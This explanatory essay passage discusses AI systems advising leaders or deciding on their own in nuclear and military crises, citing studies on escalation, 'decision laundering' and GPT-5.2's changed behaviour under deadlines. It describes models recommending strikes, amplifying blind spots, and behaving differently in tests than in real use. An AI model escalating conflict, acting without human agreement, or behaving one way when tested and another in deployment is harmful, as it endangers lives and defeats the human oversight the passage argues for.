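According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. An AI system is therefore more likely to advise a leader in a nuclear crisis than to make the decision. A good adviser could make war less likely. If both countries' advisers judged the same evidence in the same way, the countries' estimates of who would win should move closer together. But the advisers would still have different secret information, and two copies of one model could share the same mistake.

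AI advice can also make a crisis worse. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI could amplify leaders' blind spots, overload them with information and speed up escalation. Leaders could also pick the advice that suits them. If a model recommends a strike in 20% of runs, a leader who asks five times has a 67% chance of at least one such recommendation. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists "decision laundering" among the dangers of war games run by language models, and argues against using them to inform military plans without an auditable case that this is safe. For now, Matlin would use them only to look for failures in AI systems that influence decisions.

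Models may be more measured when they assess a real crisis than when they act in a simulated one. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked models about the risk of a global war during a rapidly worsening conflict involving Iran. Their answers did not assume the worst, and they treated accidents, such as a stray missile hitting a NATO base, as a greater danger than deliberate escalation by a great power. But the models had no country to defend and nothing to win, so the results are weak evidence of how they would act as decision-makers.

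An agent that makes decisions itself carries different risks from an adviser, because nobody has to agree before it acts. Payne's results are more relevant to these agents than to advisers, particularly the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines. A company that tested a dispute-handling agent only on cases without a deadline could miss how it behaves an hour before a contract expires. Even a small rate of bad decisions could matter if the agent handles thousands of disputes.

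When a model acts as an adviser, the outcome depends on how people respond to its recommendations. Someone who rejects nine out of ten reckless suggestions cuts the number carried out to a tenth, but may reject fewer with only minutes to decide. None of these crisis studies gave a model's advice to human decision-makers and measured how often they followed it.
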